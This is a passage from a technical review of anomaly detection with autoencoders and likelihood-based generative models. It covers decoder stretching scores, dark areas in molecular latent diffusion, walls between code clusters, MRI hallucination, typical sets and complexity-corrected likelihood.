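| Distance to training codes | Average distance to the nearest three of 1,000 training codes | 0.77 | 0.62–0.91 | not tested |
| Prior density | Height of the standard Gaussian at the code | 0.29 | 0.02–0.70 | 53% |

A search with no score to guide it produced 55% valid objects.

Of these, distance to training codes is the most similar to the latent density discussed in earlier sections. It predicted validity better than chance in every model, though its AUROC never exceeded 0.91. LES did better in 21 of the 22 models. Compared with all five alternatives, LES was best in 18 models, but seven of those were ties to two decimal places. Plain likelihood came closest to LES and takes about a tenth of the computing time.

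Prior density did much worse than guessing, so a check based on it would usually have scored invalid codes above valid ones. One possible reason is that the encoder spread the training codes more widely than the prior, so draws from the prior fell closer to the centre than real codes did. The results for equations fit this explanation, because the AUROC of prior density rose from about 0.4 to between 0.56 and 0.70 when training pulled the codes more strongly towards the prior. But for SMILES molecules, it stayed at or below 0.21 no matter how strong the pull was.

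#### Density after the decoder

LES starts from a density, but a density of outputs instead of codes. If codes follow the prior and the decoder turns each code into an output, the outputs have a distribution of their own. Where the decoder stretches latent space, it spreads the same probability over a larger area and the density of outputs falls. With *J* as the decoder's Jacobian, the log density of the output is

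log *p*(*z*) + *S*(*z*), with *S*(*z*) = −½ log det(*J*ᵀ*J*)

Pidhorskyi and colleagues applied the same correction for stretching along the decoder's surface. Ronen and colleagues found that the prior term log *p*(*z*) was negligible beside *S*(*z*) in all their decoders, so they defined LES as *S*(*z*) alone. LES therefore does not account for how many training codes lie nearby.

LES works on text because a text decoder turns a list of scores into probabilities for the possible characters at each position. With two possible characters, a small change in the scores shifts the probabilities about 25 times as much when each character has a probability of 0.5 as when one has a probability of 0.99. LES is therefore low where the decoder is uncertain and high where it is confident, which may be why the plain likelihood does nearly as well. The polarity score, which leaves out the step from scores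 to probabilities, does much worse.

In the pipe example, the decoder stretches latent space equally everywhere, so LES is 0 at every code. The overheating pipe gets the same LES as an ordinary reading, although the log density of its code is about 100 lower. A decoder-based score and a latent density can therefore give completely different results, and which is more useful depends on the decoder.

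Ronen and colleagues hypothesize that a well-trained decoder puts more output density where its training loss is low, and that the loss is low mostly near valid training data. They advise against using LES with a poorly trained decoder. The LES formula also assumes that different codes give different outputs. If a large region of latent space decoded to the same object, the stretching there would be zero and the score infinite, even if the object was invalid. Ronen and colleagues never observed a zero gradient in their experiments.

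#### What happened in real searches

Ronen and colleagues then ran 30 search tasks, adding LES to the quantity that the program maximises. LES raised the share of valid objects in 29 of them, but the average gain over an unguided search was only seven percentage points.

A high AUROC did not guarantee a successful search. For one SMILES model, LES separated valid from invalid codes with an AUROC of 0.91, yet only 9% of the molecules found by a search using LES were valid, up from 5% without LES. A search selects codes with unusually high predicted scores, and the share of valid codes among them may be very different from the share among random draws.

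Raising the share of valid outputs also doesn't always produce better ones. For the equations, giving LES ten times the weight raised the valid share for all nine models but did not produce better equations. In the one SELFIES model that the researchers took pretrained from earlier work, favouring codes of high prior density raised the average valid share from about 48% to 57%, but the best molecules scored lower on all three tasks. Keeping a search close to familiar codes can exclude the unusual object it was meant to find.

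### Sampled codes: molecules

In latent diffusion, a diffusion model learns the distribution of an autoencoder's codes and generates new ones, which the decoder turns into images or molecules. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) calls the parts of latent space that the diffusion model can reach but that decode to invalid molecules "dark areas". A molecule counts as valid if it passes the checks of RDKit, a standard chemistry program, and its atoms form one connected piece.

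The researchers encoded 2,000 small molecules, each with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms, and added random noise to the codes, ranging from none to half the codes' standard deviation. They decoded the results with three autoencoders: UAE, ADiT and a new one, TopVAE, whose training penalises broken chemical rules. Across all noise levels combined, 90.5% of TopVAE's molecules were valid, compared with 44.4% of UAE's and 32.6% of ADiT's.

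A second, stricter test with 10,000 molecules required each molecule to be in one piece, with the usual number of bonds on every atom. The three autoencoders' pass rates were 100%, 99.8% and 95.1% without noise, but fell to 66.2%, 2.3% and 0% at the highest noise level. Testing only reconstructions would have made UAE look almost perfect.

In a two-dimensional map of the codes, most of the invalid molecules lie in the sparse outer region. This is consistent with the claim that low density leads to bad output, but the map reduces many dimensions to two, and the same noise both moved the codes and caused the failures.

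The decoders' failure rates ranged from about a third to 100%, even though the noise was the same relative to the spread of each model's codes. Retraining TopVAE without its chemical-rule component cut its share of valid outputs from 66.2% to 2% at the highest noise level, but only to 94.1% without noise. How far a code can stray before its output breaks therefore depends largely on the decoder, so a density threshold that suits one decoder may be far too loose for another.

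A fragile decoder can still give valid outputs if the sampler's final codes avoid the regions where it fails. UDM-3D, a diffusion model that uses the UAE autoencoder, generates small molecules that are valid and connected 98.3% of the time. Its codes do pass through such regions during generation. If they are decoded at each stage, the share of valid molecules doesn't reach 80% until about three quarters of the way through, whereas with TopVAE it passes 90% after a quarter.

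Results get worse when the sampler has to go further from the data. In one test on larger, drug-like molecules, the researchers fixed part of a molecule and let the diffusion model add the rest. With five added atoms, 89.8% of the UAE-based results met the strict standard. With 60 added atoms, 5.6% did, compared with 51.4% for TopVAE. With 100, the figures were 0% for UAE and 8.6% for TopVAE. Larger molecules also have more places where an error can occur, so distance from the training codes is probably only part of the cause.

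### Sampled codes: images

Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, proposed judging a generated image by the density of training codes around its own code, reasoning that the model has had less supervision where training codes are rare. Their score is a Gaussian kernel density estimate without the normalizing constant. They took codes from 60,000 training examples, scored 20,000 random codes and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring images. For faces, bedrooms, churches and several other subjects, the lowest-scoring images showed blur, distortion and other visible faults.

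Most of this evidence consists of selected pictures. In a user study, 11 of 12 people chose the high-density set when asked which of two sets of nine images was more realistic. Images generated from high-density codes also made better training examples for a classifier than images from random codes, by up to 3.28 percentage points. These tests compare extremes with each other or with the average, so they provide little evidence of whether the score could sort images between the extremes.

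Xu and colleagues also found a counterexample in a model of breast-tissue images, where the images with the lowest density were mostly blank but their quality was fine. They suggest that such images are rare in the training set but simple enough to reproduce anyway. They warn that selecting by density would favour common cases over rare animal species or uncommon medical conditions. A smaller bandwidth helps because a small, tight group of codes can then have a high estimated density, but the group must still have enough members.

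#### Walls between groups of codes

Kalinin's analysis of variational autoencoders offers one reason why outputs between two groups of codes are often bad. If training minimises squared error, the best decoder returns the average of the training inputs that might have produced a given code. Inside a group, these inputs are alike and the average looks like one of them, but between two groups it is a blend of inputs from both.

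Suppose that the training data contain only two images, equally common, whose codes follow bell curves centred on −*m* and +*m* with standard deviation *s*. The best decoder then returns

*f*(*z*) = ½(*a* + *b*) + ½(*b* − *a*) tanh(*mz*/*s*²)

where *a* and *b* are the two images. The output changes smoothly from one to the other across a narrow strip, which Kalinin terms a wall. He places its edges where one of the two images becomes 90% probable.

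The clusters in the first section are centered at −0.95 and +0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the wall covers codes within about 0.12 of zero. About 9.4% of draws from the prior land there, compared with about 0.4% of encoded training data. A user who samples from the prior would therefore see blends about 22 times as often as one who encodes ordinary inputs.

Low density coincides with bad output here because both occur where the two bell curves meet. But Kalinin also finds cases where codes in a wall represent real data. If circles and squares are common and rounded squares are rare, the decoder may represent rounded squares in the wall between circles and squares instead of giving them their own group. A check that rejected every code in the wall would then reject every rounded square.

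A code from a rare class is not necessarily in a sparse region. When two classes are well separated in this model, the rarer class's cluster is narrower roughly in proportion to its frequency, so the density at its centre is about the same as at the centre of the common class's cluster. A density check can therefore score a class with a twentieth of the data as highly as the class with the rest.

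These results come from an idealised model in which each class is a single image and the decoder is perfect. A small test on handwritten digits only partly agreed with the model. As the pull towards the prior grew, the two groups moved closer together, as predicted, but the measured wall narrowed when it should have widened. Kalinin attributes this partly to measuring only the centres of the codes' bell curves and not their widths.

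#### Starting in the gap on purpose

Noise, distance and blending are hard to separate in trained models because nobody knows the true density. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem in which the density can be computed exactly. The data are sequences of eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. Of the roughly four billion possible sequences, only 16,384 are correct under the problem's rules. The researchers represented each sequence as 16 numbers and trained a diffusion model to generate new sequences.

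The model's sequences were correct 79% of the time. Replacing the network's prediction at each step with the best possible one, which could be calculated, made every sequence correct, so the failures came from the network's prediction errors.

Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Until about half the steps remained, runs that would end in correct sequences looked the same as runs that would end in incorrect ones. After that, the density of the noisy data split into separate peaks around the correct sequences, and the runs that would fail drifted into the gaps between them, where the density was several orders of magnitude lower. This alone doesn't show that the low density caused the failures, since mistakes the network was already making might have caused both the drift and the incorrect sequences.

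The researchers therefore deliberately started runs in the gaps. They added noise to two correct sequences and started a run from the midpoint of the two noisy codes, rescaled so that it was no shorter than an ordinary noisy code. When they did this early, while the density still had a single peak, the midpoint was as good a starting point as any other. After the peaks had separated, nearly every run from a midpoint ended in an incorrect sequence, while nearly every run from an ordinary noisy code ended in a correct one.

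This is the most direct evidence that a low-density starting point leads to bad output, but it comes from a toy problem. The midpoints also all lie between valid sequences, as Kalinin's walls lie between classes, and codes beyond the outer edge of the data might behave differently.

When the researchers went back to a point just before the gaps formed and tried again with fresh noise, at least one new attempt was almost always correct, provided they made enough. With only 5% of the process left, new attempts no longer helped. A density check during generation could therefore let the program go back and try again, while a check on the finished code can only reject it.

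Another remedy was a sampler that takes larger steps once the gaps have formed. Its samples fell in denser regions and included more correct sequences but fewer distinct ones, much as the molecule searches lost good candidates when kept close to the prior.

#### When there is a target to check against

Some decoded outputs can be checked directly, whatever the density of their codes. Tong, Sing Long and Schiavazzi (2023), in *inVAErt networks*, built a network that works backwards from a physical system's output to the inputs that might have caused it. Many inputs can give the same output, so the network takes the output together with a random latent code and returns one candidate input for each code. The method used to sample these codes significantly affected performance, but a user can run each candidate through the model of the system and check whether it gives the required output.

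### What carries over to encoded inputs

The decoder is likely to do poorly in sparse regions because it has had little training there, and between groups it tends to return a blend. This applies even when the code comes from encoding a real input, because the decoder has no better information than it would have for a sampled code.

However, the encoder decides which codes the decoder receives, and it may place an anomaly among the normal codes. The decoder then produces a sharp, valid output that doesn't match the input. This happens with the broken thermometer in the pipe example. None of the studies of sampled and searched codes could have found this failure, because they had no inputs to compare the outputs with, so every valid output counted as a success.

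Bad outputs are also rarer among encoded inputs than among sampled codes, so a larger share of rejections are false alarms. Suppose a check catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If half of all sampled codes decode badly, 90% of the rejected codes are bad. If only 1% of encoded inputs decode badly, about 8% of the rejected ones are bad, even though the check has the same AUROC in both settings.

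Some of the evidence concerns encoded inputs. In the noise experiment, the codes without noise came from real molecules, and ADiT still failed the strict standard on 4.9% of them, so decoders also fail in well-populated regions. The crystals in *MOOD* and the slanted but legitimate digit 1 that Bouman and Heskes found in a sparse region also suggest that low density doesn't reliably predict bad output.

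Low density around an input's code is therefore a reason to suspect the reconstruction, but the suspicion needs checking against the reconstruction error. It is better supported when the code falls between groups than when it falls just outside one, because most of the controlled evidence is about gaps. High density is weaker evidence of a good output than low density is of a bad one, as medical imaging shows.

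### Invented detail in ordinary scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan takes many minutes because the machine collects its measurements one after another. To shorten the scan, a hospital can collect only a fraction of the measurements and have a neural network reconstruct the full image. These networks are not always autoencoders, but like a decoder, they produce a complete image from incomplete information.

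Such a network can add a structure that the patient does not have. This is an in-distribution hallucination, meaning an invented detail in the output when the input comes from the same source as the training data. In the fastMRI challenge, a public competition for reconstructing fast scans, radiologists found invented structures in some entries, and the standard quality measures had not revealed them.

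Part of the reason is that averaging over a whole image dilutes small errors. Structural similarity, a common measure, compares two images in small windows and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect match. Suppose a network draws a false blood vessel that covers 200 pixels of a 320-by-320 image. If the similarity falls by 0.5 there and nowhere else, the average falls by about 0.001. A slight difference in sharpness between two networks could easily change the score by more than that.

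Density can't help either, because the input is normal. If a scanner collects a quarter of the measurements, many different images fit them, and which one the network returns depends on its training data. A patient with a small lesion and a patient without one may give almost the same measurements. Both scans have almost the same code, in a region full of training examples, so the network returns almost the same picture for both. More training data from the same scanner would raise the density without supplying the missing measurements.

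In-distribution hallucination is easy to confuse with extrapolation, since in both cases the network fills in information it lacks. A density check can detect extrapolation because it happens where training examples are missing. In-distribution hallucination happens because the input lacks the information, so the only sure remedy is to take more measurements.

### Measuring sensitivity instead of density

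Another test for reconstruction networks ignores the training data and asks how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a network *F* and an input *x*, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

‖*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*x*)‖ / ‖*δ*‖

over small disturbances *δ*. If changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by 0.5, the constant is at least 50. The test treats a high value as a sign that the reconstruction is unreliable. The program needs access to the network to search for the worst disturbance, but it needs no stored codes, and normal data come in only when someone sets the threshold.

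The sensitivity and density tests give the same result at the boundaries between clusters. With Kalinin's formula and the clusters at ±0.95, the decoder's output changes about 11 million times faster at a code of 0 than at the centre of either cluster, where it is almost constant. Both tests would reject the code at 0. LES would too, because it also depends on how fast the output changes, though it uses the total stretching in all directions rather than the largest, which the Lipschitz constant uses.

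Elsewhere the tests can disagree. The autoencoder for the pipe replaces each pair of readings with the nearest point on a line, so it never amplifies a disturbance, and the constant is exactly 1 for every input. The sensitivity test therefore passes both the overheating pipe and the broken thermometer, even though density flags the pipe and reconstruction error flags the thermometer.

Neither approach reliably catches invented detail. A network that returned the same healthy scan for every input would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but its output would be wrong for every sick patient. A network that always filled a certain gap with the same false vessel would also look stable. Sensitivity can reveal an invented detail only if a small change in the measurements makes it appear or vanish.

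### Sparse autoencoders and a bound on average risk

A similar question arises with sparse autoencoders, where "sparse" means that the codes have few non-zero entries. Researchers train them on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Each entry in the code, called a feature, ideally stands for something recognisable, such as a reference to a city. Anything in the activations that the autoencoder doesn't capture will also be missing from an explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of features.

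A certificate published in 2026 uses these features to bound the language model's risk, meaning its average loss on new data. The bound has three parts:

model's risk ≤ proxy risk + reconstruction-loss gap + support mismatch

The proxy risk is the average loss of a stand-in that uses the sparse features instead of the original activations. The reconstruction-loss gap is how much this substitution changes the loss, so it accounts for whatever the autoencoder failed to keep. These two quantities would be enough if new data always resembled the calibration data, the sample used to measure them.

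The support mismatch reflects how much of the new data needs features that never became active in calibration, for which calibration gives no information about the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the proxy is wrong 3% of the time, the substitution adds another 1%, and 2% of new inputs need an unseen feature. Even if the model is wrong on all of that 2%, it is wrong at most 6% of the time overall.

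The support test resembles a density check because it tests whether an input lies outside what the calibration data covered, but it examines each feature separately. Suppose the calibration data contain texts about chemistry and texts in Portuguese, but no chemistry texts in Portuguese. A new text that combines them has no unseen features and passes the test, whereas a nearest-neighbour search over whole codes could find that nothing similar had occurred. The test also counts a feature as covered if it was active only once in calibration, even though a single example is little evidence of how the model behaves when that feature is active.

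The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example, it allows up to 60 errors in 1,000 inputs but doesn't identify which inputs they fall on. The support test would flag about 20 of the 1,000, but the model may handle some of those correctly, and most of the allowed errors could fall among the other 980. Deciding whether to trust a particular output would still require a score for that input, with its own threshold and error rate.

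## What a generative model's likelihood measures, and why anomalies can score higher than normal data

A variational autoencoder assigns a density to its input, so it can score the input without a separate density estimate. On images, however, almost every anomaly can get a higher density than the normal data, so rejecting low-density inputs can fail badly.

### Reconstruction likelihood and marginal likelihood

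The reconstruction likelihood is the density that the decoder assigns to an input *x*, given a code *z*. If the model treats the difference between an input and the decoder's output as Gaussian noise, with variance *σ*² in each of the input's *n* values, then

log *p*(*x*|*z*) = −‖*x* − *g*(*z*)‖² / (2*σ*²) − (*n*/2) log(2π*σ*²)

With a fixed *σ*, this ranks inputs exactly as reconstruction error does. The rankings can differ if the decoder also outputs a variance for each value, because an error of 0.1 then counts for more where that variance is small.

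The marginal likelihood averages this density over the prior:

*p*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*x*|*z*) *p*(*z*) d*z*

Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, note that reconstruction error approximates this integral using only the code the encoder returns, and leaves out the prior. When they tested points scattered around a short stretch of a parabola, reconstruction error and latent density failed in the same ways as in the pipe example. They suspect that reconstruction error has worked in practice by "sheer luck", when the anomalies happened to lie where it could detect them.

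Estimating the integral by averaging over random codes from the prior doesn't work, because almost all of them decode to something unlike *x*. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, give the usual estimate, which draws *N* codes from the encoder's bell curve *q*(*z*|*x*) instead:

*p*(*x*) ≈ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*(*x*|*z*ᵢ) *p*(*z*ᵢ) / *q*(*z*ᵢ|*x*)

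Dividing by *q* corrects for drawing codes near one spot more often than the prior would.

### The variational lower bound

The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. Applying this to the estimate above gives the variational lower bound, which is what training maximises:

log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term is the log reconstruction likelihood, averaged over the codes that the encoder might draw for *x*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curve is from the prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian and the bell curve has mean *μ*ⱼ and standard deviation *s*ⱼ for the *j*th number in the code, the divergence equals ½ Σⱼ (*μ*ⱼ² + *s*ⱼ² − 1 − log *s*ⱼ²). The bound is exact only if the encoder's bell curve is the true distribution of codes for *x*.

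Suppose we model the pipe from the earlier example with a variational autoencoder, and the noise and the encoder's bell curve each have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Reading | Reconstruction term | KL divergence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6), ordinary | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| (10, 10), overheating pipe | 2.3 | 101.8 | −99.5 |
| (2, −2), broken thermometer | −397.7 | 1.8 | −399.5 |

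Only the KL divergence reveals the overheating pipe, and only the reconstruction term reveals the broken thermometer. The bound detects both.

However, the KL divergence compares a code with the prior, not with the training codes, so it cannot detect a code that falls in a hole.

Jinwon An and Sungzoon Cho introduced the reconstruction term as an anomaly score in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (2015). Their method draws several codes for an input, decodes each into a mean and a variance, and averages the input's density under the resulting distributions. They called this average the reconstruction probability, although it is a density. The score leaves out the KL divergence, so it would accept the overheating pipe.

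### Higher likelihood for images the model never saw

Two 2018 papers, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues) and *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi), reported that the likelihood of a whole image can be higher for anomalies than for normal data. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits in MNIST. This happened with variational autoencoders, normalising flows and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. These models never generate house numbers or digits, even though they gave those images higher likelihoods.

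The difference can be very large. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured it in bits per value, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. Their PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.12 bits per value on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.13 on house numbers. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,000 bits per image, and the model assigns a typical house number about 2³⁰⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.113 as an anomaly score.

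Rejecting inputs with high likelihood instead of low likelihood would not solve the problem. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained a flow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photographs had lower likelihoods than the house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.987. Anomalies get high likelihoods mainly when they are simpler than the training data.

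### Typical sets

The densest point of a high-dimensional distribution may be far from nearly all of its samples. A standard Gaussian over 100 independent numbers has a log density of about −92 at its centre, and the log density falls by half the squared distance from there. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 100 squared standard normal values, which averages 100, so samples lie about 10 from the centre, where the log density is about −142. The centre is 50 nats (units of the natural logarithm) denser, a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, but only about one sample in 10¹⁵ falls within a distance of 5 from it. Samples are so rare there because the volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows with the 99th power of its radius, so the region near the centre contains very little of the space.

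*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that image models behave in the same way. A Gaussian centred on a plain grey image has its highest density there but never generates anything like it. Of the inputs tried on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the all-black image had the highest density, though the model never produced one.

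Most samples from a distribution fall in its typical set, the inputs whose negative log density is close to the distribution's entropy. The entropy is the average negative log density of the distribution's samples. For the 100-number Gaussian and a margin of 10 nats, the typical set is a shell between radii of about 8.9 and 11.0, which holds about 84% of samples.

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of inputs. It compares the batch's average negative log density with the training data's average and flags the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out normal data and choosing the difference that 99% of these batches stayed below.

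With Glow, a normalising flow, trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged 14% of batches of two digits and every batch of ten. False-alarm rates were 1% to 2%. The test did worse when the anomalies' likelihoods overlapped with those of normal data. With a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged only 1% of batches of NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, even with 25 images per batch. With Glow trained on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces, so larger batches did not help.

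The test also needs a whole batch from one source, so a hospital could not use it on a single unusual X-ray. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tests a version for single images that measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.998 for MNIST digits and 0.845 for house numbers, but 0.458 for faces, worse than the 0.621 for plain likelihood.

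Serrà and colleagues also list 0.140 and 0.420 as AUROCs for the batch test on digits and house numbers. These are probably not AUROCs, since they equal the shares of two-image batches that Nalisnick and colleagues flagged at a low false-alarm rate. The batch test is therefore probably better than the listed figures suggest.

A flow maps each image to a point in a Gaussian, so one can check directly whether that point is at the typical distance from the centre. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, this check flagged 96% of two-image batches of NotMNIST but no batches of MNIST digits, even with 25 images per batch. The digits' high likelihood therefore can't be explained only by their points being too close to the centre. A flow's likelihood also includes the determinant that corrects for stretching, which the distance check ignores.

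#### A prior with only one peak

An anomaly can also lie in the typical set. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute this partly to the prior. With a single-peaked prior, a flow tends to leave some density between separate clusters of data, as in the earlier two-cluster example.

Flows trained on two clusters in two dimensions, using the standard prior, gave normal points an average log-likelihood of −3.25. Anomalies near the origin, away from both clusters, averaged −4.87. With a two-peaked prior, the anomalies averaged −40.11. Variational autoencoders trained on the trousers and trainers in Fashion-MNIST showed a similar effect. The average log-likelihood of MNIST digits fell from −1,648 to −2,822 when the prior had one peak for each kind of clothing.

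Digits still received high likelihoods from models trained on only one of the two kinds of clothing, so the number of peaks is only part of the explanation. The method also requires someone to assign each training image to a peak beforehand, using labels or a clustering algorithm. Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of the data because the full sets would have needed many peaks.

### Input complexity

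Serrà and colleagues attribute the problem to the simplicity of some images. They made images of random noise progressively simpler by averaging over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step.

An image's complexity can be measured by its file size after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was −0.90 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Therefore, an ordinary file compressor that was never trained on CIFAR-10 ranked images much as the trained model did. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers as anomalies was 0.077, compared with 0.083 for Glow.

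Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard formula. If the inputs come from a source *Q*, their average log-likelihood under a model *P* is

−KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) − *H*(*Q*)

where *H*(*Q*) is the entropy of the source. The KL divergence measures how much the source differs from the model, which is what the check needs. The entropy measures how varied the inputs are, and simple inputs have low entropy.

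Suppose the model exactly matches the distribution of normal data, a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and the anomalies come from a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Normal inputs have an entropy of 141.9 nats and a divergence of 0 from the model, so their average log-likelihood is −141.9. The anomalies have a divergence of 31.8 but an entropy of only 72.6, so they score higher, with an average of −(72.6 + 31.8) = −104.4.

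Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if the model were perfect and the two sources had no inputs in common, the divergence would be infinite and the anomalies' average log-likelihood would be minus infinity. Nobody observes this with real images, so poor fit may also contribute to the anomalies' high scores.

#### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size *L*(*x*) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per value:

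*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

A high *S* indicates an anomaly. A compressor that needs *L* bits for an input corresponds to a general-purpose model that gives the input a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so *S* measures how much better the general model predicts the input than the trained one does. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, the trained model needs 3.12 bits for CIFAR-10 and the compressor FLIF needs 4.19, so *S* is −1.07. For house numbers, the figures are 2.13 and 2.93, so *S* is −0.80. House numbers therefore score as more anomalous than CIFAR-10 photographs, although they have the higher likelihood.

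With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces. For CIFAR-100, which shares some kinds of object with CIFAR-10, it was only 0.736, and it fell to 0.535 when PixelCNN++ replaced Glow. These figures may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the anomalies with training images. New CIFAR-10 images, which are normal, had an AUROC of 0.618 under the Glow score instead of the ideal 0.5, so some of the apparent detection is overfitting.

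The result also depends on the compressor. When Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

### Local pixel correlations

Training maximises the likelihood of the training data, but this doesn't determine the density elsewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that any model with a bounded density can be changed to give chosen anomalies arbitrarily high density without changing its density on any training example. The proof keeps the density the same in tiny balls around the training examples, which hold at most half the total probability. It moves the rest of the probability into balls around the anomalies, where the density grows without limit as those balls shrink. The original and changed models have the same training likelihood,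 so which one training finds depends on the network's design.

The flows they studied consist of layers that leave some pixels *x*ₐ unchanged and transform the others, *x*_b:

*y*_b = (*x*_b + *t*(*x*ₐ)) · exp(*s*(*x*ₐ))

A small network computes *s* and *t* from the unchanged pixels. Each layer adds the sum of its *s* values to the log-likelihood, so training favours large values. Large values also magnify the output, which pushes it away from the dense centre of the Gaussian unless −*t* is close to *x*_b. The flow therefore raises the likelihood by predicting some pixels from the others.

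Neighbouring pixels in almost any picture have similar colours, so a flow can learn to predict pixels without learning what the objects in its training images look like. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. Large areas of plain colour gave particularly high likelihoods, which fits the finding that simple images score well.

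Kirichenko and colleagues then made the layers predict the top half of an image from the bottom half, and vice versa, so that neighbouring pixels no longer helped. The first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reproduced half of a digit almost perfectly. A network trained on clothing could not have worked out the missing half from the other half alone, so they conclude that earlier layers had encoded information about one half in the other, and that later layers decoded it.

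They tested the explanation by narrowing the middle of the network that computes *s* and *t* to 50 or 10 numbers, which made copying harder. Fashion-MNIST then received much higher likelihoods than the digits. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. The problem also seems to depend on the kind of data. On tables of measurements and on features from an image classifier, normal data received higher likelihoods than anomalies.

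#### Removing the local part

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by building a model that could use only local information. It predicts each pixel from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Its generated images have plausible textures but show nothing recognisable. They compared it with an ordinary PixelCNN, again in bits per value:

| Training data | Test images | Full model | Local model |
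|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Information from further away helped the full model on the kind of image it was trained on, but hardly at all on other kinds. The gain of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 400 bits per image, compared with about 60 for faces and none for house numbers.

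Zhang and colleagues therefore score an image by its log-likelihood under the full model minus its log-likelihood under the local model. This raised the AUROC from 0.074 to 1.000 for digits against Fashion-MNIST, from 0.113 to 0.969 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, and from 0.602 to 0.949 for faces against CIFAR-10. The size of the local model's neighbourhood matters, because a local model that could see the whole image would equal the full model and every score would be zero. They left out pairs that share classes, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and did not test models trained on the simpler dataset of a pair.

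### Likelihood ratios, likelihood regret and ensembles

Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from another's gives the log of their likelihood ratio. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that this helps because it cancels the entropy of the inputs, which appears in both models' average log-likelihoods. Only the difference between two divergences remains. The second model can be a compressor, as in Serrà and colleagues' score, or a local model.

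In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren and colleagues (2019) trained the second model on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations damage the objects, so this model should mainly learn the background. Serrà and colleagues quote AUROCs for this method of 0.997 for digits against Fashion-MNIST and 0.912 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. When Kamkari and colleagues applied it to a normalising flow, they got only 0.666 and 0.299. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN models, which may explain some of the difference.

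Likelihood ratios have worked poorly with variational autoencoders, for which Xiao and colleagues (2020) proposed likelihood regret instead. The method computes a lower bound on an input's log-likelihood, then adjusts the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for that input until the bound is as high as possible. The regret is the increase in the bound. For a normal input, the encoder's original output should already be close to the best, so a large regret suggests an anomaly. The method is slow because it repeats this optimisation for every input.

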